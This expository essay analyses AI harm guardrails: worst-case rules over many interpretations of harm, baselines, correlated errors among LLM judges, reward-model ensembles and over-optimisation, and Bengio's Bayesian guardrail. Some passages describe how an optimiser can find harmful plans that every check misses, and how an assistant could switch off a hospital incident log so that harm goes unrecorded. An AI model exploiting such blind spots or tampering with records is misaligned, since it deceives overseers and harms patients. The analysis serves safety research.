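MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd and ask which premise to reject. They don't accept that unforeseeable effects don't matter. If "unforeseeable" means having a probability below some fixed cut-off, we may ignore a risk just below the cut-off that pressing a button will kill one person. But we could also ignore the same risk of killing a million people, which is clearly wrong. Any guardrail that applies one probability threshold to harms of every size has this problem.

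Another reply is to forbid only harms that people intend or use as a means to their goals, as the doctrine of double effect suggests. The driver doesn't intend anyone's death. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, considers this reply promising but notes that most people want a stronger principle that also forbids running over one person on the way to saving five. The reply would work poorly for a guardrail, because many of the harms that designers worry about are side effects.

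Charlotte Unruh gives a more useful reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She argues that when an act increases nobody's risk of harm, given what was known beforehand, reasons against doing harm are no stronger than reasons against allowing it. Nobody has reason to expect the trip to the supermarket to make them worse off, so the driver may go.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar idea with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian if that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is as likely to be a patient as a pedestrian, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk of dying, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it. Their verdict is easier to accept for the ambulance than for shopping, because the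 community knows exactly how its ambulance will kill people.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether harm carries enough more moral weight than benefit for the argument to work. Having a child, like going shopping, leads to countless unforeseeable harms and benefits, yet few of the philosophers concerned think it wrong to have children. If most lives contain far more good than bad, having children and going shopping might both be permissible even under a strong preference for avoiding harm.

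MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", since the expected benefits of improving the distant future could be large enough to outweigh the remote harms. The Forum article argues that this would not help, because by the same reasoning any act that makes a long human future more likely is almost certainly wrong.

### Defaults and baselines

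A designer could name a *default action* for the system to take whenever the rule forbids everything. This works if the default is safe on every interpretation. In the exploding-bandit game, the guardrail could reject all ten arms without killing anyone. But the cancer patient's hospital must either tell her the diagnosis or withhold it, and each is harmful on some interpretation. Whoever chooses the hospital's default has therefore already judged which harm is more acceptable.

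Doing nothing can be as harmful as acting. In an example that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. Lying still seems to be killing her, not just letting her die. MacAskill and Mogensen are unsure what makes this case different from ordinary inaction. The self-driving car that was eight seconds from a collision also had no harmless way of doing nothing. Handing the decision to a nurse is often better, but only if the patient can wait, and the nurse then has to choose between the same two options.

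Alternatively, the guardrail could count only the harm that an action adds to a *baseline*, which is what would have happened otherwise. The result for the cancer patient depends on the baseline. The table gives the largest increase in the probability of harm on either interpretation:

| Baseline | Added by telling | Added by withholding | Allowed at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She isn't told | 0.05 | 0 | Both |
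| She is told | 0 | 0.35 | Telling |
| She has no cancer | 0.50 | 0.45 | Neither |

The first two baselines both permit telling, so a designer wouldn't have to choose between them in this case. Under the third, the assistant is responsible for distress that comes from the disease. That seems unfair, but any rule that simply adds up the harm following an action uses this baseline.

Subtracting a baseline would also let the driver make the trip, because the drive is no more likely to cause remote deaths than to prevent them. But it can hide harm. In the example by Richens and colleagues, the treatment that killed some patients adds no deaths overall compared with the other, because the recovery rates were equal. If the guardrail instead counted each person who ends up worse off than they would have been, it would detect those deaths, but it would also count everyone who dies as a remote result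 of a drive to the shops.

A baseline can also excuse contributing to harm. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms trader who knows that a dictator will buy weapons from a competitor if the trader refuses to sell. The sale adds nothing to the killing, but most people would still condemn it. In her thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), Unruh therefore counts an act as harming if it makes a difference to a harm or causally contributes to one. A baseline test only detects whether the act makes a difference. A designer who relies on it must assume that an AI system is allowed to take part in any harm that would happen anyway.

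### Catastrophes and narrow tasks

Conflicts between interpretations become rarer if the guardrail forbids only catastrophic harm. People who disagree about whether a missing tip harms a waiter would probably agree that an epidemic is a harm. Distress and disregarded wishes would not count under this narrower rule, so the assistant could choose between telling and withholding on other grounds. Bengio's 2024 proposal already focuses on major harms such as deaths.

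Some conflicts would remain, because both options can lead to catastrophe. Nuclear power risks a catastrophic accident, and replacing it with coal causes warming that is perhaps also catastrophic. The threshold also has to fall as the possible harm grows, as the example of the two buttons showed. If a designer accepts a 0.05 chance of one death and wants the same expected number of deaths at every scale, the limit for a million deaths is a 0.00000005 chance. It would be hard to show that any important decision meets that limit on every plausible theory.

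The restriction also leaves smaller harms outside the guardrail, however many there are. America Magazine makes this complaint about Sunstein, who supports protection against catastrophic pollution but would have people pay to avoid smaller industrial risks, such as those that kill 100 people in every million, or 30,000 in a country of 300 million. An assistant that sends millions of messages could likewise do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe.

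The remaining way to avoid the problem is to give the system a narrow task. An assistant that only schedules appointments never has to decide whether to tell a patient about her cancer. A doctor decides instead, and can talk to her first. This is often the best arrangement, but it assumes that the serious harms are outside the task and that somebody else is dealing with them.

Arsenic regulation shows how that can fail. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency described places where the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close. The residents dug wells, and their water was worse than before. Under a rule based only on the companies' water, this would have counted as a success.

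Even an appointment reminder can cause harm whether or not it names the department. If it mentions oncology, the patient, or a husband who sees her phone, may learn from it that she might have cancer. If it doesn't, she may think the appointment is unimportant and miss it.

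## Can a strong optimiser find harms that every interpretation misses?

An appointment reminder that mentions oncology is harmful on any interpretation that covers privacy, so a guardrail with such an interpretation can catch it. But the worst-case rule lets a plan through if no interpretation in the plausible set covers the harm it does. How often this happens depends on whether the interpretations miss the same harms, and on how the system finds the plans it submits to the guardrail.

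Suppose a guardrail uses five interpretations of "harm", each of which misses 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given harmful plan is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers 2% of harmful plans, and their other mistakes are independent. Each still misses 10% overall, but the chance that all five miss a given harmful plan rises to about 1 in 50.

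Even permitting 200 harmful plans may sound tolerable. If the 10,000 harmful plans are among a million in total, and the guardrail permits all the harmless ones, only about one in 5,000 permitted plans is harmful. Agreement among the interpretations is therefore strong evidence that a randomly chosen plan is safe.

An optimiser looks for the permitted plan that best serves its goal, rather than choosing at random. If harmful plans serve that goal best, perhaps because they cut corners, it will choose one of the 200 every time. The five interpretations still agree as fully as before, but their agreement is now almost no evidence that the plan is harmless. This can happen without the optimiser knowing about the blind spot or intending any harm, as long as it searches widely and discards the plans that the guardrail rejects.

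It would help if the five checks made independent mistakes, but a wide enough search would still find a harmful plan that they all miss. The chance that at least one harmful plan passes all five is about 10% with 10,000 such plans and 63% with 100,000.

### How often different checks fail together

A guardrail may well use language models to suggest or apply interpretations of harm, and different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the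 time.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the human annotators, so a "wrong" model had sometimes only sided with a minority. That makes the models look worse than they would on clear cases, but people are divided about harm too.

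Comparing the checks two at a time doesn't show how often they all fail. Suppose there are four equally common harms, A, B, C and D, and three checks that each miss two of them. If the checks miss A and D, B and D, and C and D, then all three miss D. If they miss A and B, A and C, and B and C, then no harm gets past all three. In both cases, any two checks share exactly one missed harm, so a designer who looked only at pairs couldn't tell the cases apart.

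*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. All 67 language models tested failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Similar results have appeared in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared forecasting errors are a problem for a guardrail that has to predict an action's consequences.

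The Colombian results also give a reason to use the worst-case rule. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A guardrail that rejects a plan whenever any model objects could catch a harm that only one model recognises, which a majority vote would miss. It would also raise more false alarms, and an optimiser could still look for plans like the other 1.6% of questions, which every model got wrong.

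### The extreme burrito

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about conservative concepts. He warns that even a simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous instances, and that a powerful optimiser may find them while looking for the best permitted instance by some other standard. If designers rely on the concept for safety, a single dangerous instance could be enough to defeat it.

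Suppose an AI has to make the burrito with the longest shelf life, and its concept of a burrito allows six preservatives, each up to the highest amount found in any approved burrito. If one in ten permitted burritos is close to the limit for any given preservative, and the amounts are independent, only one in a million is close to the limit for all six. A cook who made permitted burritos at random would almost never make one of these, but the AI would make one every time because it is maximising shelf life. Because these burritos are so rare, people may not know whether they are safe to eat.

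Adding more interpretations of "safe burrito" shrinks the permitted range, but the AI will still go to the edge of whatever remains.

Besides flagging unusual steps for a user to check, Yudkowsky suggests defining "conservative" to exclude any object that is the only permitted one with the special property the AI is looking for. The burrito full of preservatives would then be excluded, because the AI picked it out of a million for its shelf life. Yudkowsky leaves open the problem that this definition might exclude everything, since anything an AI plans has at least the special property of having been planned by the AI.

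### Hypotheses missing from the set

The Bayesian guardrail is supposed to avoid blind spots by considering every theory that the evidence leaves plausible. In practice it would have to estimate the posterior with a neural network, and Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error that the network could make:

- *Missing hypotheses*: the network overlooks a theory that the evidence supports.
- *Spurious hypotheses*: it takes seriously a theory that the evidence doesn't support.
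- *Inaccurate probabilities*: it has the right theories but gives them slightly wrong probabilities.

A spurious hypothesis can cause a false alarm, but the correct theory remains in the set and can still block a harmful action. Developers can make inaccurate probabilities more accurate with more training, and can measure and allow for the remaining error. Bengio considers missing hypotheses the most serious danger, because without them the guardrail may be confidently wrong about harm.

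Missing hypotheses are also hard to detect. Developers can check any hypothesis the network generates against the data, but the network hardly ever generates the ones it is missing. If a hypothesis should have a posterior probability of 0.2 given the evidence, but the network assigns it one in a billion, a million samples have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

Inaccurate probabilities can be more serious than Bengio suggests if the guardrail uses a cut-off. In the earlier example with five theories, theory C was only just inside the plausible set at α = 0.1. If the network had put C's posterior at 0.09 instead of 0.10 and added the difference to theory B's, C would have dropped out of the set and the bound on harm would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.02.

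Bengio proposes several remedies for missing hypotheses. Developers could draw theories from a second, more exploratory generator as well as from the network. The system could spend longer searching for theories when it faces a difficult decision. It could also include theories that people have already written down, such as those in the scientific literature, and discard any that contradict the data. A prior that favours short descriptions would give these theories more weight, because referring to a published paper takes far fewer bits than spelling out a new theory.

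If this worked, the system would miss only theories that people have also missed. That would be an achievement, but it would offer less protection against an optimiser that looks for plans nobody has thought of.

Bengio also points out that the same network would both suggest actions and check them, so a theory missing from the check would be missing from the planning too. The system therefore couldn't deliberately exploit the gap. It could still do harm by accident, since a plan that looks attractive under the theories the network has may be dangerous for a reason none of them covers.

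This argument does not apply when the guardrail checks a different agent, which is one of the uses LawZero intends for its system. The agent might have learned things that the guardrail's network has not. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the guardrail's risk estimates.

### "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded"

Another danger is that the correct theory starts in the plausible set but later drops out. Suppose a hospital assistant learns about harm from an incident log kept by nurses. On the theory the hospital intends, the variable H equals 1 when harm occurs, while on a rival theory it equals 1 when the log records harm. As long as the nurses record every harm and nothing else, the two theories predict the same data, so no evidence can favour either.

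Then the log omits a patient who has plainly suffered harm. Suppose the intended theory gave this omission a probability of 0.01 and the rival gave it 0.99. If the two theories were equally probable before, the intended one now has a posterior probability of 1%, and a second such omission would reduce it to about 0.01%. Because the data always come from the log, when the log is wrong the evidence favours the theory that is only about the log.

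The next table shows why this matters for an assistant that is able to switch off the log. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Harm occurs | Log records harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a record without consent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Switch off the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share a record with the log off | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

With both theories in the set and a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail rejects sharing the record whether the log is on or off. But it lets the assistant switch off the log, because that isn't harm under either theory. Once a few unrecorded harms have removed the intended theory from the set, the guardrail also lets the assistant share records.

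The solution that Bengio and colleagues describe works only if the intended theory counts tampering with the log as a harm in itself. The second row then has a worst case of 1, so the guardrail rejects the action. If α is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the recording process fails, so a guardrail could try to block the first attempt at tampering, whenever it comes.

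This protection has two gaps. First, a log can also fail by accident, such as when a nurse forgets an entry, and the guarantee ends with the first failure of any kind. Second, someone must have thought to count tampering as a harm, and none of the three interpretations in the first hospital example (bodily injury, being worse off and a breach of the patient's wishes) obviously covers a change to the hospital's software.

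### Ensembles of reward models

The experiments that come closest to testing the worst-case rule under strong optimisation are from chatbot training. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The responses improve at first, but eventually they get worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Each reward model is then one interpretation of "a good response".

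*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models. The five shared the same training data and pretrained base, and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could measure "true" quality as often as they liked. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people.

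Coste and colleagues optimised against the ensemble in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes up to 12,500 responses to a request and the ensemble picks the one it scores highest. When they ranked responses by the lowest of the five scores, they saw no over-optimisation, even with the flipped labels. Ranking by the average led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped, because one model that scores a response too highly can pull up the average. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones.

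The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself. Using the lowest score reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and quality dropped noticeably.

These are good results for worst-case scoring, but true quality was measured by another model, which may give high scores more readily than people would. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and made the reward models more diverse. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models per task, giving 25 per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combined reward models built from different pretrained models, while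 a *finetune ensemble* combined reward models built from the same one.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half of the time on two of the tasks. This diversity helped on summaries of Reddit posts, where the responses chosen by a pretrain ensemble beat those of the original model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that using an ensemble's lowest score worked less well overall than using the average or the median, though with smaller models it slightly beat the average on the Reddit task.

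They also found errors that every member of an ensemble shared:

- Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists.
- Training on Reddit summaries doubled their length and the amount of text copied from the original post.
- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers.

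The ensembles in these tests used the average score, but using the lowest would not have helped where every member rewarded the same fault. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, as they should, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. Optimisation moves the language model into that region. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as making decisions with a misspecified model, which is close to what Bengio means by a missing hypothesis.

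Reward models that differ only in their random seeds are a hard test for the worst-case rule because they are likely to share mistakes. Interpretations that a designer makes different on purpose, such as one about injury and another about privacy, should share fewer. However, models that have more in common can take less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single network with several scoring heads did as well as a full ensemble while using less time and memory, but the heads share nearly all of that network.

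Another kind of conservatism may backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models whose initial training was more conservative exploited their reward models more when training continued. The optimiser maximised the ensemble's average score, so the result isn't evidence against using the lowest score.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Suppose three judges all give a response 8 out of 10. They would give the same scores whether its quality is 8 or its quality is 3 and they all overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation from the judges' scores alone can identify an error they all share. Disagreement among judges reveals only the errors that differ between them.

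Changing how the guardrail combines the scores doesn't help either. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual methods from one formula,

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each judge's score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. For scores of 8, 8 and 2, the result is close to 6 at one extreme and 2 at the other, and it is 3.1 when β is 1. For scores of 8, 8 and 8, it is 8 whatever β is.

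Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the average score is likely to overstate the quality of the best-scoring response. Under certain assumptions about the errors, and leaving aside any error that is the same for every response, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where K is the number of responses and v is the variance of the average error. The table gives this limit for judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, in standard deviations of one judge's error:

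| Number of judges | Best of 10 responses | Best of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Going from five judges to an unlimited number barely lowers the upper limit on the overstatement, while searching a thousand times as many responses doubles that limit. A designer with correlated judges may therefore gain more by restricting the search than by adding judges. But the actual overstatement can be much smaller than the limit.

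In a test on school maths problems, where an answer key gave the true quality, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers from a small language model. Five judges chose somewhat better answers than one. No other way of combining their scores, including taking the lowest, did reliably better than averaging them. The test is weak evidence because only 3% of the answers were correct.

A designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to detect a shared error. Afrin and Shihab's method compares the judges with two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated. The answer key was one of these measures for the maths problems, but 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit on the error, and they estimate that it would take about 100,000. A guardrail against harm has no answer key, so somebody would have to find out what the actions did to the people affected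 and then decide whether it was harm.

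## Does this avoid having to specify human values?

Deciding whether an action harmed somebody requires a judgement about values. Designers who guard against every plausible interpretation of harm hope to make fewer such judgements, because they don't have to say which interpretation is right. As long as the right one is in the set they guard against, the guardrail will reject any action predicted to do major harm under that interpretation. Bengio made the same argument about theories.

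Suppose there are 1,024 candidate interpretations and one of them is right. Picking it out takes ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the list (10 bits). Narrowing the list to 64 takes only four. A guardrail that checks all 64 can leave the other six questions unanswered, and these may be the hardest, such as whether breaking a promise to a dead person harms them.

The price of leaving questions open is usefulness. Suppose that each interpretation forbids 1% of useful actions and that their mistakes are independent:

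| Information about the right interpretation | Interpretations left | Useful actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 bits | 256 | 92% |
| 4 bits | 64 | 47% |
| 6 bits | 16 | 15% |
| 8 bits | 4 | 4% |
| 10 bits | 1 | 1% |

Real interpretations overlap, so the losses would be smaller. But designers who know less about what people mean by harm still have to forbid more to protect them.

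The count of 10 bits also leaves out the work of drawing up the list. If a full definition of harm takes 1,000 bits to write down, there are 2^1000 possible definitions of that length. Somebody who produces a list of 1,024 that includes the right one has already supplied 990 of the 1,000 bits. The guardrail saves six bits, which is small compared with those 990.

This overstates the difficulty, because the set doesn't have to include the exact definition. Any broader interpretation protects people just as well. For example, if the right interpretation counts breaches of medical privacy as harm, "any disclosure of personal information" covers them all and is easier to write, though it causes some extra false alarms. Several interpretations can also provide this protection together, as long as each harmful action is too risky on at least one of them.

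### Where value judgements enter

Somebody has to supply the candidates, the prior, the cut-off for plausibility, the threshold and the evidence about harm.

Listing candidate interpretations of harm takes some knowledge of values, but less than value loading does. A designer has to know that people care about privacy, but not how much of it they would give up for better health. Knowing whose harm might count is harder. A designer who never thinks of animals, for example, won't list any ways to harm them. One way around this is to include an indirect interpretation, such as one Dalrymple and colleagues mention, which defines harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. The designer doesn't need to know their judgments, but somebody must specify who counts as wise, and the system must predict what those people would conclude.

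Bengio's 2024 proposal avoids a handpicked list of interpretations by considering every computer program, which makes the prior more important. A prior that favours short programs can still favour some values over others, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language has a ready-made term for injury but needs 30 extra bits to define humiliation, an interpretation that includes humiliation starts out about a billion times less probable than one that doesn't. Evidence can correct this only if the two interpretations predict different observations. People don't need to know the right values to choose a language, but they do need to notice when it makes some harms hard to express. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could engineer the prior or the data collection so that an honest system steers towards harmful outcomes, and their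 argument assumes that nobody has.

The guarantee requires a low cut-off for plausibility (α in the 2024 bound), but designers who find the result too cautious will raise it. How far they should raise it depends on how bad the harms would be if an unlikely interpretation were right, compared with the benefits that the guardrail blocks. Making that comparison requires a rough sense of what matters to people, but not a theory of it.

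Setting the threshold is a value judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine how much risk is acceptable, and describe a *societal risk curve*, which shows how many accidents of each size a society will tolerate per year. They give the example of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade, but engineers alone can't settle whether that is low enough.

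One threshold for every interpretation also treats a 5% chance of a broken leg like a 5% chance of embarrassment. A designer who finds that absurd can set separate thresholds, but then has to judge how much worse a broken leg is. That is the kind of comparison value loading requires, and the guardrail was supposed to make it unnecessary. (Choosing a default or a baseline involves similar judgements.)

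Most of the system's knowledge of human values would probably come from the evidence it learns from. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developer doesn't need to write down a safety constraint, only to construct a process that generates data containing information about harm. They leave constructing that process to future work. A hospital, for example, could use nurses' incident reports, patients' complaints or lawsuits. Nurses record falls and wrong doses, patients complain about rudeness and long waits, and lawsuits mostly come from people who can find a lawyer. The same mathematics would produce a different guardrail from each source. If the hospital used incident reports, whoever designed the form would decide much of what the system could learn about harm, even without writing a definition of it.

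### Is there a right interpretation?

The containment argument assumes that one interpretation is right. Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, there is a precise height at which a man becomes tall, and presumably a precise point at which an injury becomes harm. The plausible set could then contain the right interpretation even though nobody could ever identify it.

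Many people doubt that vague words have hidden boundaries. *Supervaluationism*, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, does not require them. A supervaluationist considers every *admissible* way of making a vague word precise, meaning every way that fits how competent speakers use the word. A claim is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible lines for "tall man" run from 180 to 190 centimetres. It is true that a man of 200 centimetres is tall, because he is above every admissible line. A man of 185 centimetres is above some lines and below others, so the claim that he is tall is neither true nor false.

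The worst-case rule treats harm similarly, allowing an action only if "the risk of harm is acceptable" is true on every interpretation in the set. It therefore rejects borderline cases of unacceptable risk as well as clear ones. Such a guardrail doesn't need a single right interpretation, as long as its set contains all the admissible ones. The 2024 bound for data of any kind suits this view because it can protect people under several interpretations at once.

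Under supervaluationism, oddly, it can be true that something exists without being true of any particular thing. "There is an exact height at which men become tall" is true on every way of drawing the line, but no particular height is the cutoff on all of them. Similarly, every interpretation of harm might permit some option for the hospital's cancer patient, while no option is acceptable on all of them. It is then true that an acceptable option exists, but the worst-case rule still rejects every option. This matters more for guardrails than for language because the hospital has to do something.

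An interpretation can also be plausible without being admissible. Early in its training, a system might take seriously the idea that "harm" means making somebody bleed, which would forbid blood tests, though no competent speaker means that. More evidence should remove such misreadings, and ideally only those. But evidence about usage can also remove an admissible interpretation because few people write about it. A system that learned from American newspapers, for example, might rule out the European view of tipping.

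The word "admissible" is itself vague, a problem that philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. If 180 centimetres is an admissible cutoff for "tall man", then 179 probably is too, and perhaps 178, but 150 is not. The same problem arises for harm. Suppose a vaccination leaves an arm sore for one day. The guardrail allows it if the strictest interpretation in the set counts pain as harm only when it lasts at least two days, but rejects it if the set also includes an interpretation that counts one day of pain. How people use the word "harm" doesn't determine which set is correct.

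The worst-case rule makes this problem worse, because the strictest interpretation in the set determines the verdict, and that is often the interpretation that least clearly belongs there. If a designer also tries to guard against every admissible way of drawing up the set, each extra layer of caution brings in stricter interpretations, until a moment's discomfort counts as harm. Averaging is less sensitive to doubtful interpretations, since one with a small weight barely changes the result.

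The vagueness of "harm" matters least for the worst harms. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People who disagree about whether a sore arm counts as harm can still agree on most of the pathogens to include.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

A manager's instruction to "tell the family" is ambiguous because she may mean the patient's husband or all the patient's relatives, but the assistant can ask her which. If two people understand an instruction the same way and still disagree about whether the result is harmful, asking what they meant won't settle the disagreement.

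Developers often see such disagreement when they pay people to rate a chatbot's answers for safety. They usually collect a few ratings and keep the majority verdict. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), researchers instead gathered over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, about 1,900 each, from large and varied groups. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity, not bias. That paper also introduces a standard way to record who rated a dataset, including their gender, race and age, so that later users can check whose judgements they are relying on.

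The identity of the raters matters because the same numbers can have different explanations. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call an answer harmful:

- If the 30 were careless, more ratings will show that the answer is harmless.
- If they misunderstood the question, a clearer question will bring them round.
- If the answer mocks old people and the 30 are the old people in the group, the split will remain however many ratings the developer collects.

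A majority vote gives "harmless" in all three cases. A guardrail given only the 30% figure couldn't distinguish them either. DICES records two locales, five main ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders, and describes these categories as a limitation. It also says more work is needed to determine how such disagreement should affect safety decisions.

The worst-case rule would give the 30 who disagree a veto. That may be right for the old people whom the answer mocks. But the rule can also impose a group's interpretation on people who don't share it. Many Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting a blood transfusion is gravely wrong. A hospital respects this by not giving them blood, but still gives it to other patients. A guardrail that applied every group's interpretation to every patient would stop all transfusions.

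It would be better to apply each person's interpretation only to what happens to that person. This works for transfusions because the hospital can treat patients differently. It doesn't work for a town's water supply, where one resident considers added fluoride a harm and another considers it harmful to leave children's teeth unprotected. Both drink the same water, so the town needs some way to decide, such as a vote.

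The idea also excludes people who think that what others do in private harms society. A designer who excludes them takes a side in an old argument about liberty, though many of us would be glad to see them excluded.

### Getting an honest estimate of harm

A good set of interpretations helps only if the system reports what it predicts under each one. A neural network might represent internally that a patient has suffered, yet answer questions about the patient by predicting what a nurse would write. Researchers call the problem of extracting the network's own information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

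One of the 2024 paper's co-authors raised this problem when posting Bengio's summary of the paper on two AI safety forums. The co-author expected readers to ask whether building the Bayesian system was the hard part, and whether it would involve eliciting latent knowledge to estimate harm. The co-author answered yes and thought Bengio would probably agree. The aim was "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

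The problem is relevant to values because training by example requires somebody who can recognise the right answer. If people label only the harms they can see, a system can get a perfect score by predicting their labels, and training does not reward it for reporting harms they would miss. People would need to recognise harm better than those labels reflect, or find another way to make the system report the harms they miss.

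The 2026 design by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead requires the system to consider, when somebody in the data claims that X is true, that the claim may have been made because X is true. The system must state its reasons in ordinary sentences and give each sentence a probability, which then affects its answer. Training penalises reasons that only look plausible, because their probabilities will be inconsistent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, since a network could hold information that it cannot put into words.

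They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical exchanges with each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given dangerous error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

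The example is much less reassuring about misunderstandings of harm. If a system's idea of harm leaves out growing emotional dependence, it may misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for the same reason, without any coordination. If the exact posterior contains the same mistake, the predictor won't count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by that posterior. To prevent this, the design depends on semantic coverage, the assumption that the system still treats the intended meaning as possible.

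### Does the guarantee assume what it should prove?

The 2024 bounds hold only if the true theory has a prior above zero, so the list must include the right interpretation of harm. It seems that somebody could confirm this only if they could recognise the right interpretation, in which case they could use it directly and wouldn't need the rest of the list.

But people can know that a group contains what they're looking for without knowing which member it is. If a murder took place on a moving train and nobody got on or off, a detective knows from those facts that one of the passengers did it, even with no reason to suspect any particular one.

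A designer could get the same kind of assurance by including every computer program of up to 1,000 bits. If the right interpretation is that short, it must be on the list. But a worst-case rule that forbade anything any of these programs classified as harmful would forbid practically everything. To get a useful guardrail, the designer needs a shorter list and some other reason to trust it, for instance that it includes every interpretation anyone has defended in print. That is a respectable reason but not proof, because people may not have thought of the right interpretation yet.

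So the guarantee is conditional rather than circular, and nobody can check the condition by mathematics alone. The less a designer knows about values, the longer the list has to be, and the less the guardrail will allow. Bengio and colleagues hope to weaken the condition by finding bounds that need only partial theories instead of a model of the whole world.

### The claim that no specification can be complete

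Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the more sweeping objection that a complete specification of harm is impossible. Young first considers three simpler attempts. Two of them, a list of harmful outcomes and a method of predicting harm in advance, turn out to be circular. To show that the list has missed an outcome, for example, we need an idea of harm that doesn't come from the list. Otherwise a defender of the list can reply that the missing outcome wasn't harmful. The third, a system of formal rules, fails because nobody can prove that the rules cover every harm, and because people come to recognise new kinds, such as emotional harm.

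The central argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether a case is harmful, and let I be the information in the system's specification. The *entropy* H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is before we consult the specification. The *mutual information* I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever the truth about harm is external to the system, so some uncertainty must always remain. The proof is a sketch with two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that is not in I. A perfect specification would contain all of that information, which contradicts the first step.

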